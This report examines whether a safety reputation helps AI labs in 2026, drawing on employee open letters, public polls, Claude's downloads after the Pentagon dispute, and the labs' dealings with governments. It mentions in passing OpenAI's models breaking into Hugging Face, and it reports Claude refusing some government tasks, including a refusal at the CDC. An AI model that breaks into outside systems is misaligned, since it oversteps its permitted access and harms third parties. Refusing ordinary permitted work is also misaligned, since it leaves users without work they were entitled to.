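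Dario Amodei signed the statement, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it, so their employees were unlikely to displease management by signing. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the effort, Allwork.Space (2026) reported.

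Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count that Andrew Trask made on the first evening, using LinkedIn for the number of employees. Trask found that 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8%) had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. This fits the idea that Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. Anthropic's rate could also be higher if its chief executive had signed and organisers there had circulated the letter widely before publication. OpenAI's total later rose from 350 to 394.

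Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signatories of "softpedaling" because they said society "may need the option to buy time" without mentioning extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was softer than the danger justified but thought it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatures. The trade-off between strong demands and signatures was real, since thirteen people had signed a demand for the right to publish secrets as a last resort, while more than 1,200 signed a request for government help.

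A letter that is easy to sign can still change what people do next. John Schulman, who now works at another AI company, said in a comment on his signature that the statement would establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). An employee who had worried alone could now find hundreds of colleagues who shared a similar worry. That should make a later, more confrontational letter easier to organise, although managers could also read the list of names.

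### Pressure without a public letter

OpenAI employees won at least one concession in 2026 without publishing anything. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the fund. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing on internal Slack messages. The concession may have been smaller than it looked, because one of the fund's operatives still called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

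Internal pressure depends on staff feeling safe to apply it. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. In a later statement to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, it said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR, but Korbak said managers had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR.

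Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they understood them. They asked OpenAI to honour its recent promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its most advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set clear rules for working with outside experts. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

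Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons. But even if the firings were justified, they could discourage staff from speaking. A researcher who doesn't know which rule Korbak broke can avoid breaking it only by talking less to outside evaluators. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. Hilton and colleagues had requested much the same protection more than two years earlier.

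### Staff as enforcers of a lab's promises

| Letter | Demand | Who signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Altman's return | 747 people, 97% of staff | Altman returned |
| DeepMind staff, May 2024 | An end to military contracts | Nearly 200 people, about 5% of staff | Google later dropped its weapons pledge |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Freedom to criticise labs over risks | 13 people, 6 of them anonymous | OpenAI was already changing its exit paperwork |
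| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Anthropic's limits on military use | Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help to prepare for a slowdown | 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI | Both companies endorsed it |

In the bond model, staff can damage a lab by leaving if it breaks a promise. The 2023 letter showed that they have this power. Within days, OpenAI's staff defeated the board that was legally responsible for the mission. But nearly everyone had to threaten to leave together, with another employer ready to hire them, and they used their power to protect the company and its chief executive.

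A few per cent of the staff can't make a comparable threat. If OpenAI loses about 21% of its people a year, the rate estimated for its researchers in 2025, about 180 of its 10,473 employees leave in an ordinary month. If all 350 of its first-day signatories had resigned in July, their departures would have equalled about two months of normal turnover. Losing its chief scientist would still have affected the company, so the roles of the people threatening to leave can matter more than their number.

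Former employees are freer to criticise a lab, which is why they wrote the court brief and supplied most of the signatures on "A Right to Warn". But they can no longer withhold their labour, so they have to persuade a judge, an official or the public to act for them. Current employees could do more damage and often know the most about a broken promise, but they are less able to speak openly and usually stay anonymous when their employer disagrees with them.

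Staff also have to believe a promise is worth enforcing. None of these letters asked Anthropic to restore the commitment to pause that it dropped in February 2026. Its employees may have been afraid to object, or unwilling to risk their shares just before a stock market listing, but many may have agreed with the decision. The 546 who signed "Pacing the Frontier" endorsed the claim that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Jared Kaplan used a similar argument to defend the change.

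## Surveys and consumer behaviour

In 2026 one national poll ranked Anthropic among the most respected companies in America, while another found that about three quarters of young adults distrusted its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both can be right, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. *What does the public think about AI*, a review published by the research group GovAI, reports that results in this field depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

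### How many people have heard of the labs

In mid-March 2026, two to three weeks after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, Caltech researchers asked 2,187 registered voters which technology companies on a list they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reported that 47% had heard of Anthropic, 74% of OpenAI and 96% of Google. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up, so random box-ticking was rare.

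Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less, and 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Someone who works in government or the media could easily overestimate how well the rest of the country knows the company.

People can also recognise a company's name without knowing much about it. The polling company Morning Consult regularly asks American adults whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. In March and April, 73% had no opinion on Anthropic and 44% had none on OpenAI, according to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions between 23 March and 3 April. Even when a question listed six AI companies and most of their chatbots, most respondents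 didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

None of these pollsters reported asking who had founded or financed a lab. But half of voters hadn't heard of Anthropic, so very few can have known that Jaan Tallinn was an early investor.

Elon Musk is the exception, because nearly everyone knows who he is. Slingshot Strategies read people his warning that AI is a bigger danger than nuclear weapons and asked if they trusted him to manage the risk. Most did not, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he was warning about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to the job than most people. Musk is a poor test of public trust in safety-minded backers generally, because people have strong opinions about him for many other reasons.

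### A high rank among people who know the company

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies Americans think of most readily. Axios reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in May 2026. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was 1 point.

The Harris Poll compiled the list by asking 6,226 people in December 2025 which companies had the best and worst reputations. It then surveyed another 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March 2026. Each person rated two companies they were "very" or "somewhat" familiar with, scoring them on six dimensions of reputation. Each company received about 325 ratings.

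Anthropic's rank therefore shows what people think of it once they know something about it. These people probably follow AI more closely than average, and many may use Claude. Harris weights its results to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, but weighting can't turn an AI enthusiast into someone who has never used a chatbot. A similar pattern appears in Britain, where YouGov found that Claude had the highest ratings from its own current and former users, according to Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*

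The small number of ratings affects the partisan gaps most. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points and about 130 supporters of each party rated a company, chance could move the gap by 5 points in either direction. OpenAI's 12-point gap is probably real. Anthropic's true gap could be several points but is probably smaller than OpenAI's.

The poll can't show whether Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use earned it the high rank, or whether the public forgave it for dropping its commitment to pause, because both events overlapped with the fieldwork. If Harris spread its interviews evenly, about three quarters of them took place before Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February. There is also no earlier score for comparison, because this was Anthropic's first time in the ranking (The Washington Times, 2026).

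### Young adults' distrust of Dario Amodei

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab published a survey of people aged 18 to 34. They named nine technology leaders and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). There were 1,088 respondents (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*).

Only 24% of respondents trusted Amodei, compared with 31% for Sam Altman of OpenAI, 30% for Musk and 29% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft scored highest, at 35%, and Alex Karp of the defence contractor Palantir scored lowest, at 19%. Altman's 7-point lead over Amodei is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, and it came a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging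 Face.

The published figures for trust and distrust add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have chosen "don't trust". If 40% of respondents knew who he was and everyone else chose "don't trust", the 24% who trusted him would be 60% of those who knew him.

Morning Consult's figures show how much the treatment of these people matters. The last column leaves out everyone without an opinion.

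| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |

The same survey answers can put either Anthropic or OpenAI ahead on trust, depending on how people without an opinion are counted. Anthropic leads by 65% to 58% if they are left out, as in the Harris poll. If they are counted as not trusting the company, which seems to be roughly how the CNBC question worked, OpenAI leads by 32% to 17%.

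The polls' results also differ partly because Harris asked adults of all ages about companies, whereas CNBC asked young people about individuals. Morning Consult found that Generation Z, its youngest group, trusted AI brands much less than millennials did. People may also like a company's product without trusting its leader. Claude's popularity could therefore help Anthropic's score, although few of CNBC's respondents are likely to have been regular users. In a separate Generation Lab poll of 1,075 people in the same age group, 20% had used Claude in the past month and 61% had used ChatGPT (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*).

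Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain all of the distrust, since Nadella is much less famous than Musk but scored better. Amodei's warnings may also count against him. He has repeatedly predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and 45% of respondents in the CNBC poll expected AI to harm their careers. A safety researcher might admire his candour, but a 22-year-old looking for work may hear the prediction as a threat because Amodei's company is building the technology. Amodei has called the industry's problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to decades of scepticism towards big institutions, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). That may be true, but such scepticism doesn't explain why he scored lower than Altman.

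Gemini's lead in the table is some evidence against the idea that safety-minded backers win public trust. Google is best known for its search engine, and few people are likely to connect Gemini with the worries of DeepMind's founders. Comparing Gemini with Anthropic is slightly unfair, though, because one is a product and the other is a company. In the United States, net trust (the share of people who trust something minus the share who don't) was 18 points for ChatGPT but only 9 for its maker, OpenAI. Claude might score higher than Anthropic too.

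### An unpopular industry

A lab with a good reputation still has to overcome the public's poor opinion of the whole industry. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over on Anthropic's behalf. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey and below the federal government at 20% (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic paid for the research and chose the questions, but it had no obvious reason to make its own industry look bad.

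Independent experts did far better, at 43%. A respected safety researcher may therefore lose public credibility by joining a lab, because people may start to see them as part of a company.

People want caution. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% put prioritising safety over growth among their top three choices. But in a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026, only 13% agreed that American AI companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do, and 12% that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. Few people are therefore inclined to believe a lab that says it puts safety first, but a lab that convinced them might gain a great deal.

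To win public trust, a lab's reputation for safety would also have to address the public's fears. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of people were worried about job losses. In Morning Consult's, only 20% saw a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilisation. Many of the labs' early backers were worried mainly about that risk, so the labs' reputation for safety concerns a danger that most people aren't worried about.

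YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had negative opinions of AI companies, though they disliked tobacco and gambling companies far more. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, put the share with negative opinions of AI companies at three in five.

Survey questions about the AI industry as a whole can't show whether people trust one lab more or less than the others. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked Americans on 13 November 2026 how trustworthy they considered "the leaders of major AI companies", five days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement against Anthropic. Even if trust has fallen sharply since then, asking the same question again would not show which company's leaders had caused the fall.

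Morning Consult's tracking of individual brands is more useful for judging how the public reacts when a lab's priorities change. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. In that time, OpenAI's net trust fell by 2.2 points and Anthropic's rose by 1.4. With 2,000 respondents a month, chance alone could produce changes of about 5 points for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic, so neither change is good evidence of a real shift in trust. Gemini gained 6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

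The Washington Times blamed OpenAI's declining image partly on its move towards profit, but neither the Harris rankings nor Morning Consult's figures test that explanation. YouGov found that people in Britain who had heard of ChatGPT still rated it above the average AI brand in almost every respect, despite the controversy over OpenAI's structure.

### Researchers' trust in the labs

AI researchers know more about the labs than the public does, but the best-known survey of their trust in particular companies dates from 2019. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how much they trusted various organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook and national militaries.

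The surveyed researchers distinguished between companies. But the survey took place before Anthropic existed and three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how researchers compare the labs today.

### Downloads and cancellations after the Pentagon dispute

The fastest change in consumer behaviour came at the end of February 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. By Saturday, 28 February, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Some users began boycotting ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026), and the boycott became known as QuitGPT.

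The market research company Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). It also estimated that nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on the Saturday as on the day before, and that daily deletions over the four days to 3 March averaged about three times their level in the previous month.

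ChatGPT's audience barely shrank, though. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some of that was probably a normal weekend dip, because the total was only 2% lower than on the previous Saturday. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. At that ratio, Claude's audience would grow by 60% if just 1% of ChatGPT's users moved to it.

Anthropic's advertising is another possible explanation. 9to5Mac reported that Claude entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign that mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT. But Sensor Tower's rankings imply that Claude was back outside the top 20 by 22 February. The effect of the adverts had apparently faded before the dispute came to a head, so the second, larger jump probably came from the dispute. Anthropic had also recently made it easier to transfer saved information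 from other chatbots.

Deleting a free app takes almost no effort, so most of this behaviour is weak evidence of conviction. Payments are somewhat better evidence, and Claude's revenue from in-app purchases rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday.

They were responding to Anthropic's decision to give up a large contract to keep a limit that anyone could understand, and few of them can have known much about the company's founders or investors. In Slingshot Strategies' survey a few weeks later, several people praised Anthropic for its stance on surveillance and military use without being prompted about the dispute. People from both parties praised the refusal after hearing a description of it, although the description was rather flattering.

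Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause that same month, and the download figures show no sign that consumers objected. A few may have left because of it, but the many new users would have hidden their departure. This fits the prediction that users keep trusting a lab until someone they know of objects in public, though most users had probably never heard of the commitment.

### How long the switching lasted

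The boycott faded much faster than Claude's growth did. People deleted ChatGPT about five times as often in March as a year earlier, but only 2.3 times as often in April, according to Sensor Tower figures quoted in AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*. Part of that increase is expected because ChatGPT had more users than in 2025. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled to 2.91% in March, then slipped to 2.66% in April, TechRadar (2026) reported.

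Use of Claude's app kept growing. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from an app-data company, put Claude at about 4% of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps in February and 10% in March. Apptopia also reported that Claude's US share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, and the June brief put it at about 17%. Growth continued for three months after the event, which a short-lived protest wouldn't produce.

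But most of Claude's new users seem to have kept using ChatGPT. ChatGPT's American share fell about 7 points, from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, while Claude's rose nearly 12, and ChatGPT had been losing share every month since December. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT. In January, 58.3% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, and that proportion had risen by May.

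Claude's quality probably explains much of the later growth. The American Bazaar, citing Sensor Tower and TechCrunch, reported that specific events often prompt people to switch, but that Claude had also gained a strong reputation as a tool for work and kept its users nearly as well as ChatGPT did. People may have tried Claude because of the dispute and stayed because they liked the product. A reputation that attracts customers in this way could be valuable to a lab even if they soon forgot why they first came.

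YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) found that by August only 6.1% of American adults who had used generative AI in the past month preferred Claude to every other tool, compared with 33.7% for ChatGPT and 18.2% for Gemini. Gemini had also gained the most support that year, without help from a boycott.

Those August figures predate Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, so they can't reflect any reaction to it. If public criticism by a lab's own researchers can drive users away, the effect might appear in Claude's usage that autumn. It would be hard to isolate, because Anthropic's models also compared poorly with its rivals' that quarter.

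## How governments have treated labs with a safety reputation

A reputation for safety seems to have helped labs get a hearing from officials, at least before 2025, and it gave Anthropic some influence over state law. There is very little sign that it has made officials more lenient after an accident.

### Access to officials in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed safety standards, outside audits and a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. He also told senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI. The senators were unusually friendly, and one asked if Altman would be qualified to administer the rules.

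Altman's openness about the danger probably helped, but ChatGPT was so popular that senators would have wanted to hear from its maker whatever he thought about the risks. A later hearing offers a partial test. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". He had supported the idea two years earlier, when it was well received, but his access doesn't seem to have suffered from the change.

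Anthropic's early access to the White House is better evidence that reputation matters. The White House invited the heads of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a meeting on AI's risks on 4 May 2023. Anthropic had at most 300 employees that year and had released Claude only in March, while Meta, which was much larger, wasn't invited. Anthropic's size can't explain its invitation, though officials may have been impressed by its founders' work on GPT-3 rather than by their concern about safety.

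### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company credit only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024.

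OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, while the average company met 16. Anthropic's stronger reputation for safety didn't come with a better score. The gaps between the three labs are too small to be meaningful, because the two researchers who scored each company initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements.

The study also measured only what companies disclosed. Just one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a lab could have done excellent work in private and received no credit. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Neither earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team, though Google did.

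Wang and colleagues pointed out that the White House set up no way to monitor whether the 16 companies kept their commitments. It therefore had no routine way to discover that one of them, Apple, had published evidence for only four of the 30 indicators.

### Lobbying on state and federal law

Anthropic has had some success in getting governments to copy its practices. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks, and in 2025 a California law, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish one.

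Anthropic used its influence to change California's earlier bill, SB 1047. It asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to limit the state's power to act before a disaster had happened. After they accepted several of its requests, Dario Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that AI safety rules should come from the federal government.

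Anthropic's reputation for safety probably mattered here. A bill that even the most safety-minded lab disliked would have been easy to dismiss as unreasonable, so legislators had a good reason to satisfy the company. But Anthropic used its position to weaken the bill or, as its defenders would put it, to make it workable. The governor vetoed the bill despite Anthropic's approval.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. OpenAI had asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European schemes in place of California's. Anthropic gave up fairly little by supporting the law, since the company itself said it would formalise what it and other leading labs already did. A law modelled on the labs' own policies can easily share their weakness. SB 53 makes a developer publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes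 the new version with a justification. That rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, which it did in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect.

The labs had also differed on whether Congress should override state AI laws. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025, while Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to ban them for ten years. This made Anthropic's draft AI bill more awkward when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would have overridden some state laws. It also would not have required model evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

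After the draft became public, Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Careless drafting could explain the wording. Another possible explanation, based on the bond model, is that a company has less reason to protect its reputation in a document it expects to stay confidential.

### Accusations of capture

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought these advisers would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had between them backed both labs. That December Politico reported that RAND, a think tank also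 funded by Open Philanthropy, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

The reporting gave sceptical officials a reason to discount anyone with a connection to effective altruism, though it didn't show that a lab was directing the advisers. People who fear AI would support licensing even if no company stood to gain. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

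That October, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about being afraid of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI adviser, responded with a similar charge against the company. He accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied a week later, listing areas where the company and the administration agreed, mentioning its defence work, and pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

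The exemption is a good answer to the charge of regulatory capture as it applies to start-ups, but rules that resemble Anthropic's own practices could still burden large competitors that work differently. However, a company that wanted to capture its regulators would normally avoid annoying them, and Anthropic kept supporting rules that the White House opposed.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's principles hadn't stopped it from doing defence work before this. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the approvals that followed. The Department of War gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after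 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud-security authorisation for unclassified work. An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years came in July, and a deal to supply all three branches of government followed in August. Throughout, the department's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

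Amodei thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democracy and that the law hadn't caught up with it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He had no objection in principle to fully autonomous weapons, which he thought might one day be critical to national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable to control them. He had offered to help with research on reliability, and said the department hadn't accepted.

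Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said publicly that the military "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how it used AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might also have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic complained that legal language in the department's last offer would let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

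The argument about the limits made them seem much stronger than they were. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. He said the department was threatening to treat his company as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

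At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Fortune's *Judge*, 2026). A formal determination followed on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

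The refusal was strong evidence that Anthropic cared about the two limits, because it put more than the contract at risk. The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, and staff alone cost the company $1.7 billion in one quarter of 2026. But Anthropic also knew about the threatened designation when it refused. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company later presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company that didn't care about the limits would hardly have taken that risk over clauses it couldn't enforce. The rush of new users and the supportive letters from rivals' staff came afterwards, and Anthropic couldn't have counted on either.

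### Two rulings on the designation

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws, and it won in one of them.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that officials couldn't trust Anthropic because the company had grown hostile in the press and had criticised the department's views on AI.

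Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation and told the company "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures. She accepted that the department was free to pick another supplier.

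As Lawfare described the government's argument, officials distrusted Anthropic and feared that undisclosed guardrails, which reflected the company's private view of morality, could endanger troops. They were treating Anthropic's principles as evidence against it. Claude's ability to refuse some requests may reassure a customer who worries about AI, but it may also make a general wonder whether Claude will refuse his requests.

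On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Department of War's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). By two votes to one, the judges found ample support for the view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad.

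Lin was unimpressed by the government's repeated references to a 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The appeals court also rejected the free-speech claim. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. However, the refusal and the support for regulation came from the same beliefs.

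The two rulings can both stand because they concern different measures. Unless a higher court intervenes, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the administration can't enforce the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

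Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed the two judges in the appeal majority, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted when the same panel refused to suspend the designation in April. But George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, so the judges did not simply vote with their parties. The briefs supporting Anthropic also came from a mixed group, including Catholic theologians, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a taxpayers' group. Most of them probably wanted to limit the government's power to punish a company, and may have had no opinion about Anthropic's safety record.

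### Warnings to investors

In October, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, because customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

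Prospectuses list risks even when they are unlikely, so these warnings aren't forecasts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies routinely warn about changes in policy, especially if they sell to the government. It is less common for a company to cite its own principles as the reason officials might oppose it.

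A hostile government also weakens the financial incentive that is supposed to make a lab keep its promises. In the earlier example, a lab gained $200 million a year from being trusted, so at a discount rate of 20% its reputation was worth $1 billion. If officials cost it $150 million a year for as long as it keeps its promise, the net benefit of keeping it falls to $50 million a year, which has a present value of $250 million. The lab would then break the promise for a gain of $500 million, which it would previously have turned down. Anthropic held out in February, but a poorer company with the same beliefs might not have.

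### Export controls and investigations

Safety problems most clearly tested whether governments would be lenient with these labs. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. Anthropic disabled two of its models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

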